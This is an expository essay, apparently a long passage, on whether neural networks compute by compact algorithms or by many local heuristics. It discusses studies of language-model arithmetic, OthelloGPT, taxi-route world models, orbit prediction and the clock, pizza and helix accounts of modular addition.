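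Ladyman accepts that purposes matter but denies that they alone determine which descriptions are good. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell treated any body as a particle if the distances between its parts did not matter to the investigation, so even a planet can be a particle for some purposes. But classical mechanics is not a good theory of electrons for any purpose. Ladyman also thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science in one respect, because its patterns appear in only one kind of data. Scientists became convinced that atoms exist when very different methods gave the same figure for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. A circuit has similar support when patching, ablation and direct study of the weights all identify the same parts. This support is weaker than the support for atoms because all three methods draw on the same set of numbers.

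## The view that models use many local rules rather than a compact algorithm

A network may perform some tasks using thousands of small rules, each slightly raising the scores of some answers, rather than one main mechanism. Researchers call such a collection of rules of thumb a bag of heuristics. An idealized circuit, which leaves out the parts of a network that matter least to a task, would have no main mechanism to keep for such a task. The most detailed case for this view comes from a study of arithmetic published in October 2024.

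### Arithmetic in four language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method, such as column addition, or by recalling answers from their training data. They studied two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", combined two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operations. Each answer was a single token, so the models had to produce "158" in one step.

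Most of the detailed results concern the smaller Llama model, which gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. To find its arithmetic circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the value of one component at a time with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. A few attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From about the middle of the network's 32 layers, the steps that process each token separately then build up the answer at that position.

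Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing every activation outside it with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They measured faithfulness by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score, on a scale where 1 is the whole model and 0 is the model with every component's activation replaced by its average. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. The test used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so this figure doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of all sums right.

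Nikankin and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough for high faithfulness. Different operations relied on partly different neurons, so the researchers treated each operation as having its own circuit.

### How a neuron votes

One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtraction prompts whose answer is between 150 and 180. The layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the product to the vector at the last position, which raises the final scores of the tokens from "150" to "180". On "226 − 68 =", the neuron therefore raises the score of 158, but also those of 157 and 171. The model gives the right answer because other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and 158 gets the largest total increase.

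Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types. Some neurons respond when one of the two numbers, or the result, is in a certain range. Others respond to a certain remainder, as when the result is divisible by 8, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 5 in the tens place. Some respond when the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction supports the answer 0. In division, a neuron may support a few unrelated results. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't support any particular answer, but pass information to later layers.

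Nikankin and colleagues classified a neuron by comparing the prompts on which it had the greatest effect with the prompts that fit a proposed rule. They counted the neuron as following the rule if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For each arithmetic operation, they classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons, 200 in each of 16 layers. The threshold is lenient, and because there are many possible ranges and remainders, some neurons may match a rule by chance. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating the errors by hand.

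### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the rules they had assigned to neurons were meaningful. In one, they removed all the neurons that followed a given rule, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on the others. They said accuracy did not fall further because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their rule, and because neurons that follow other rules also support each correct answer.

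In the other experiment, for each prompt, they listed the rules that fit its numbers and correct answer, then removed the neurons that followed those rules most closely. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model needs for a particular sum, which would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary.

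The model's mistakes were harder to explain. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered wrongly. The wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had expected that the model might have too few rules for them. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, so weak support is a likelier cause of the mistakes than missing rules.

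Nikankin and colleagues used published copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training to check whether the bag of heuristics was left over from early training or had replaced an earlier method. They found the same kind of rules at every point they examined, starting with the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. At each point, the neurons that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every point. This differs from grokking, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes as an abrupt change from memorized examples to a more compressed, general solution.

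Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves by looking for patterns that people can recognize. The 9% of neurons they could not classify may follow rules they did not think of. Their method could also miss a simple pattern spread across many neurons. Other researchers have described language models as adding by representing numbers on a helix, or by using two separate paths, one that computes the rough size of the answer and one that computes its last digit.

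### OthelloGPT's board and its rules

OthelloGPT is a small, eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The model's input is a list of moves, such as C3 and C4, not the board. Yet researchers can read from its activations, with high accuracy, whether each square is empty or belongs to the player about to move or the opponent. If they edit the activations to represent a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on that board.

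These results suggest a compact algorithm, in which the model works out the board and then finds the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues, looked at how the model carries out each step. One rule they found for working out the board is roughly "if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player. Later layers correct the mistake, so the model takes longer to identify the right owner.

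For the second step, they counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal. Individual neurons in three of the layers detected 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Each of these neurons detects a few arrangements that make one particular square a legal move. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves.

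Ablation gave weaker support here than in the study of arithmetic. Removing a neuron of this kind in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move it supported by only 1.5% on average, though the effect on other squares was far smaller. In the last layer, such neurons suppressed legal moves, perhaps because the model has to spread its predictions evenly over all of them. The researchers presented the bag of heuristics as their best guess and said they couldn't rule out that the model also learns a single succinct algorithm.

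The two findings about OthelloGPT are compatible. The board can be a variable in a short algorithm even if the network computes each square's value from many unreliable rules, just as the algorithm for comparing pairs doesn't specify how a network tests for equality. Someone who counts descriptions at several levels as algorithms can say that OthelloGPT computes the board state and then the legal moves, using a bag of heuristics for both.

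### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for compact structure in a network's behaviour. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from slightly altered shortest routes and some from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal.

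A driver with a coherent map would treat two routes to the same corner alike, because both leave the same ways to continue. Vafa and colleagues scored the models on this from 0 to 1, and the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 while the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the second model's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have had to pass over other streets. The shortest-route model completed 99% of rides without an illegal turn, but only 6% when they replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

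Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model, although the results above are often taken as evidence that the models learned tricks instead. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a corner next to its destination, the model usually chose the turn that led there from the new position. Another part of the activations indicated the direction of the destination.

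Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns to interference. The model represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in activation space. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the model may act as if the taxi were somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal after each move partly fixed the problem. The share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1.

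Results on the taxi test also depend on the network's size and training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh and others repeated the test with narrower, 48-layer networks and found that depth helped considerably. They also chose test journeys that did not require longer planning than the training rides. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrow network trained on random walks made fewer illegal turns than the original, much larger one.

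The evidence for an internal map is much weaker for the models trained on shortest routes. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one of these models and 17% in the other, although both had a working compass. The model with a good map also made illegal turns, as did the models without one, so illegal turns alone don't show whether a network uses a compact method.

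It is also unsafe to infer a compact algorithm from consistent behaviour. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on two Othello networks as well. The one trained on championship games failed, but the one trained on synthetic games, as OthelloGPT was, did well and played near-perfect games even after detours. If OthelloGPT uses a bag of heuristics, then many local rules can produce behaviour about as consistent as a compact algorithm's.

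### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately even for new systems. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, which should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's mechanics. It predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks.

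This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by forces. A network that fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continued the curve would have a compact algorithm for orbits, but it could still fail a test about forces. The test measures what the network learns easily from a few new examples, which is only indirect evidence about how it predicts orbits.

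*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure more specifically to how the 2025 network represented space. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training it had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. Gravity depends on distance, and distances can't be calculated reliably from such a map.

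Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the positions in the training data, which kept small errors from building up. The resulting networks predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. When the researchers also limited the networks to the most recent positions, they found that the networks represented Newton's forces instead. Small design changes can therefore determine whether a transformer learns a compact law and which law it learns.

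Results from other tasks are also mixed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents good future moves and depends on these representations in some positions, which is hard to explain if it only reacts to patterns on the current board. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* whether language models can follow objects that characters carry from place to place in a story. The models did about as well when invented words replaced the names of the objects, so they were not relying on familiar associations between objects and places, though heuristics based on sentence structure could still explain the result. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model can combine general mechanisms with cruder heuristics,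 so whether it uses a compact algorithm or many local rules may depend on the task.

### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

Even if a model adds and subtracts entirely by having many rules vote, it still follows a procedure. In an invented example with three rules, the model is given 226 − 68. One rule votes for every number between 150 and 180, another for every number that ends in 8, and the third for every number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The answer is the number with the most votes, 158.

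| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 4 when divided by 7 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 172 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 88 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Only three numbers between 150 and 180 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The answer follows only from all three rules together.

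We can find out which rules apply to 226 − 68 without knowing the answer. Rounding the numbers to 230 and 70 gives an estimate of 160. The last digits are 6 and 8, so the result ends in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8. Divided by 7, 226 leaves 2 and 68 leaves 5, and 2 − 5 = −3, which is equivalent to a remainder of 4. Each rule therefore does a small part of the subtraction. Other researchers have proposed a similar account of small networks that do modular addition. Their account is based on an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

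Removing one kind of neuron need not ruin the answer. If we add a fourth rule that votes for numbers that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 9, 158 gets four votes. We can then delete any one of the four rules, and 158 will still have more votes than any other number from 0 to 300. With only the original three, deleting any rule produces a tie. Similarly, a model with many overlapping rules can still answer correctly after losing one, as the Llama model often did.

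Working out which rules apply, adding their votes and choosing the largest total takes a fixed number of definite steps. This procedure has Knuth's five properties of an algorithm. A model that works this way therefore has an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, and the title of Nikankin and colleagues' paper overstates their conclusion. In the paper, they claim only that language models may not use "a single, cohesive algorithm", and they contrast heuristics with "robust" algorithms.

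### Short algorithms and general ones

A more plausible claim is that the model has no short algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found about 3,200 important neurons for addition, and there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300. Even if each neuron's rule took ten times as much space to describe as one entry in a table of sums, the list of rules would be only about a third as long as the table, though still far longer than the instructions for adding in columns. By Dennett's test the rules could be a real pattern, but the list would not reproduce the model exactly, because its descriptions fit the neurons only roughly and omit how strongly each neuron affects the output.

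A large number of rules can also have a short description. One reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks, which might look like unrelated heuristics if a machine performed them all at once. The reader suggested a test based on Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple yes-or-no operations. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. Theorists call a series of circuits uniform if a single program can generate the right circuit for every size. By analogy, a list of heuristics would count as a crisp algorithm if a short description could generate it.

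OthelloGPT partly meets this condition. The rule about trapping a line of discs generates all 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, so this one rule explains many of the neurons that detect them. Nobody has found a similar explanation for the rules that decide who owns each square. Another reader noted that the obvious method updates the board after every move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers. Applying many approximate rules in parallel may be close to the best that a network of this shape can do.

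The length of a model's method doesn't determine whether it generalizes to all inputs. A list of the legal moves in every Othello position would be long but complete, whereas the short rule "the answer is always even" fails for half of all sums. OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time, so its rules cover its task almost completely, though a simple program would never predict an illegal move.

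Arithmetic is different because there is no largest number. A neuron that raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 5,226 − 68, whereas a person who can subtract in columns continues to the next column. A model that relies on such neurons could handle larger numbers if training produced a range rule for every new size. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers up to 300 and single-token answers, so they showed that the method makes mistakes within a limited range, not how it performs outside it.

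Tokenization may also help explain why Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics. In the models they studied, "226" is one token, so the digits 2, 2 and 6 are not separate parts of the input. Subtracting in columns requires separate digits, and the researchers caution that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

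## Modular addition in small networks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Researchers train small networks on this task with each number as a single token, so the network has no digits to add in columns. Before training, it also has no information about the order of the numbers.

### Adding by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums, and it learned to do nearly all the rest correctly. They concluded that it turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles with formulas from school trigonometry.

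A clock with 12 hours makes the method easier to follow. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |

The next step combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

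cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, the position of 3 on the clock. To find the answer, the network gives every candidate c, at angle C, a score:

cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C = cos(A + B − C).

The score is highest, at 1, when C matches the total angle. But 2 and 4 are close behind with 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest rivals would be only 0.0015 behind. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once. On a second circle each number might be 150° beyond the one before, five times as far as on the first. Researchers call these multiples frequencies. Adding the scores for frequencies 1 and 5 gives:

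| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

### The evidence for the method

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They found these with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of cosine and sine waves at these five frequencies. The method's formula, with one cosine per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores.

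Ablation gave stronger evidence. The researchers measured its effect on the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answers more probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they instead deleted only the ten directions in activation space that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

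The part of the network outside the circuit therefore slightly worsens performance on balance. This fits the view that circuits are idealizations, because a description that ignores the rest loses nothing that matters to the task. But the simplified network performs better than the real one, so it is not an exact copy. Getting the real network's exact probabilities would still require the tensor description, although that network's loss was already so small (about 0.00000024) that the difference has no practical effect.

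The account was less complete in the middle of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using waves of a single frequency captured at least 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The other 79 neurons fitted less well. The researchers also did not explain how the neurons compute the products, such as cos A cos B, that the trigonometric formulas require.

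### A circuit that grows before it shows

These networks show grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples late in training. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much each earlier version of it depended on them.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized its examples, and removing the five frequencies made little difference. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing them increasingly hurt its performance on the training examples, but the network still failed on new sums. Its loss on new sums then fell suddenly, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorized solution disappeared. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The circuit can do the task with smaller weights than the memorized solution needs.

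This supports treating the circuit as more than a convenient summary, because it revealed a change inside the network thousands of passes before the network's answers on new sums improved. The tensor description contained the same change, but nobody would have known where to look for it. However, the measurement depends on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

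### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks often add in another way. They called the method above the clock and the new one the pizza. They compared two one-layer transformers that both got every sum right modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and in the other, the attention step mixed the tokens in fixed proportions.

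The pizza method starts with the same points on a circle but averages them. For 7 + 8 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), at an angle of 225° from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 11 + 4, the midpoint is (0.183, 0.183), at 45°, and doubling gives 90° again. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line, so the lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza.

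A network can double an angle without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. ReLU units can compute the absolute values, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues think the attention step makes this possible.

The pizza method has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9, although the three pairs have different sums. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are so close to the centre that the scores are weak. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a candidate c these scores:

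clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes it possible to tell the methods apart. Zhong and colleagues used two measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Standard attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | How much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.85 | 0.17 |
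| Gradient symmetricity | Whether small changes to the vectors for a and b affect the scores in the same way | 0.33 | 0.99 |

They also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle, the network got 33% of all sums right. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza method predicts. The full network avoids these errors by combining circles with different frequencies.

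Rumelhart and McClelland held that the algorithmic level covers which problems are hard for a system. By that standard, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms, because adding numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle is hard only for the pizza. The two networks compute the same function, so comparing their answers could not have revealed this difference.

The boundary between the methods is less clear than the two examples suggest. When Zhong and colleagues tested networks with different mixes of fixed and learned attention, the method changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks changed at a higher share. But some networks seemed to use the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of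 those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add.

### How neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had tried every input to check that the nonlinear step doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how it does so in networks with fixed attention. Each neuron has a preferred angle and is active only if the midpoint lies within 90° of it. An active neuron raises the scores of answers near twice its preferred angle. For example, a neuron with a preferred angle of 225° mostly raises the scores of answers near 90°, since 450° is the same direction as 90°.

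For each frequency, the neurons' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. When the network adds up their contributions, the total is greatest for the answer at twice the midpoint's angle. Yip and colleagues compare this to estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow rectangles, with one neuron per rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an exact integral:

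∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc), with φ running from −π to π.

Here, s is the direction of the midpoint, k sets the frequency, and φ identifies the neuron. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate's angle kc equals 2s. In the network they studied most closely, the angle in each neuron's output weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires. They found the same pattern in 150 other transformers. They also used the explanation to give a compact proof of a bound on the nonlinear step's error.

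No single neuron doubles an angle. The doubling appears only in the sum over many neurons.

Two later papers prove that a similar arrangement works when a neuron has separate preferred angles for the two inputs. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), each neuron adds a wave for a to a wave for b and applies ReLU, and the chance of a right answer approaches 100% as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a comparable result for networks built from square waves as well as cosine waves. Such neurons are therefore enough for the task, but it takes experiments to find out whether trained networks use them.

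### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The discovery of the pizza algorithm was a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, defended it by arguing that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

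That algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. On the 12-hour clock, these moduli can be 3 and 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 and the two numbers have no common factor. To add 7 and 8, first take their remainders when divided by 3, which are 1 and 2 and add up to 0 modulo 3. Their remainders when divided by 4 are 3 and 0, which add up to 3 modulo 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3, so 7 + 8 is 3 on the clock.

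Some frequencies give exact remainders. At frequency 4 on this clock, each number is 120° beyond the one before, so the numbers occupy only three positions on the circle, and each position corresponds to a remainder after division by 3. The numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 share one position, and mathematicians call such a set a coset.

The theorem cannot split up a prime number such as 59. But at frequency 20, adding 1 to a number moves it 20/59 of the way around a circle, so adding 3 moves it one full turn plus about 6°. The numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 are therefore neighbours on the circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their account, a network learns several random frequencies. At each frequency, different neurons respond when the answer is in different approximate cosets, and the network outputs the number with the most support across all frequencies. This resembles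 the voting rules for 226 − 68, but here one short recipe generates all the rules.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few frequencies are enough. Their formula implies that for a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus of 11,300, eight frequencies give an even chance that it leads by more than 0.8. The number of frequencies therefore grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as does the maximum number of smaller sums in the exact theorem.

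They tested the account on transformers of both kinds and on networks without attention, with one to four layers and many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted. In the first layer, they could usually replace each neuron's activation with the sum of a wave for a and a wave for b without reducing accuracy. For later layers of transformers, they also had to include waves for a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders.

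The last result is the best evidence that the remainder theorem is a good comparison, because neither the clock nor the pizza account predicts it. But McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to follow the exact theorem whenever the modulus has factors. They adopted the looser version after finding that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't, and that neurons with either kind of frequency behaved in much the same way.

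The definition of an approximate coset is loose enough to allow any number of neighbours on the circle. With 59 numbers, a wave at frequency 20 that peaks at 0 is positive for 29 of them, almost half. Knowing that an answer is among 29 numbers is much less informative than knowing its remainder. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave will satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets, and they attribute the simplicity of the proof to the power of their definition. Most of the evidence for the shared algorithm is therefore evidence that neurons follow waves, which Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues already believed.

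### Is the clock a real alternative?

Much of the same group later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that transformers with fixed attention and those with learned attention represent sums in almost the same way, and that the clock circuit does not occur in practice. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and pizza methods. In both, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' values before ReLU lay in two dimensions, and the values formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza method predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern.

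Their third kind of network had no attention and received the two vectors side by side. It kept a and b separate, which requires four dimensions and gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Averaging the two points turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as computing the same map from a torus to a circle by different intermediate steps.

However, gradient symmetricity still clearly separated the two kinds of transformer in their own measurements, although their text describes the two as very close on every measure. They also found that learned attention acts as a weak nonlinear step, so some neurons already contain waves for the combined inputs. The clock and the pizza may therefore differ in degree in trained networks. An independent test would help, since the two papers share several authors.

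Despite the dispute, the researchers agree that the numbers lie on circles, that a few frequencies carry most of the computation, and that the scores peak at a + b. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found the circles and calls the circles a robust regularity. The waves also appear in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), which used an unusual training method. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. The researchers disagree mainly about the step between the circles and the scores, where Nanda and colleagues had the least direct evidence. Accounts of the published networks' algorithm changed at least twice, while the tensor descriptions of those networks stayed the same.

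### Where the levels fall

Much of the dispute depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. Like Moschovakis with mergesort, McCracken and colleagues allow one algorithm to have several implementations. For modular addition, there are at least four levels of detail:

| Description | Networks that share it |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo n | All networks that give the right answers |
| Approximate remainder theorem | All the designs McCracken and colleagues tested, by their account |
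| Clock or pizza | Networks with similar attention, by Zhong and colleagues' account |
| Tensor description | Only networks with identical weights |

The claims in the middle two rows can both be true. By Sun and Toneva's definition, two networks can share an interpretation at the level of remainders but differ at the level of midpoints and angles. Whether all networks learn the same algorithm therefore also depends on the level, and a claim of universality is vague unless it specifies how much detail the networks must share.

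Marr's levels do not settle which row is the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues call the approximate remainder theorem a "universal abstract algorithm", but in an appendix they also call it a solution at Marr's computational level. That level states what a system computes and why, and here the "what" would be addition modulo n. The remainder account also specifies representations (approximate cosets) and a procedure for combining them, so it seems to belong at the algorithmic level. It could still count as part of the computational "why", since it explains why a network needs only a few frequencies, and the clock and the pizza would then be rival algorithms for carrying it out. If the account is algorithmic instead, they are either implementations of it or more detailed algorithms. The experimental results would be the same under either classification.

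## Addition in large language models

Circles like those in small networks also appear in language models, which learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text rather than from tables of sums. This seems to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules. Differences between the models studied can't alone explain the conflict, because both accounts use evidence from GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Either one account is wrong, or the rules and the circles are two descriptions of the same mechanism.

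### Numbers on a helix

Zhou and others reported in 2024 that language models encode numbers as waves, known as Fourier features. According to *Close enough?* (2026), they studied GPT-J, Phi-2 and a version of GPT-2 XL with extra training. Slow waves, which repeat only after many numbers, helped the models approximate the size of an answer, while fast waves helped with remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

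Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a straight line to the waves. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% right. In GPT-J, the activations for a number a contained waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one direction in which the activations grew steadily with a. The researchers described each number with nine quantities:

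a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T gives a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. All numbers that end in 7 share a position on the T = 10 circle, and all odd numbers share one on the T = 2 circle. A circle and a line together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each full turn leads back to the same side, but higher up. Here four circles share one line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix.

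A line alone would be enough for addition if the model could place numbers on it precisely. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations accounted for 99.7% of the variation, but adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The circles may therefore protect the model against small errors.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they took the first number's activation from one sum and patched it into another, either whole or in a simplified version. They then measured how much the patch raised the score of the answer to the sum the activation came from. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each version.

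| Version of the activation | Quantities used | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 4,096 | 8.34 |
| Helix | 9 | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 8 | 6.83 |
| Directions in which the activations vary most | 9 | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 9 | 3.09 |

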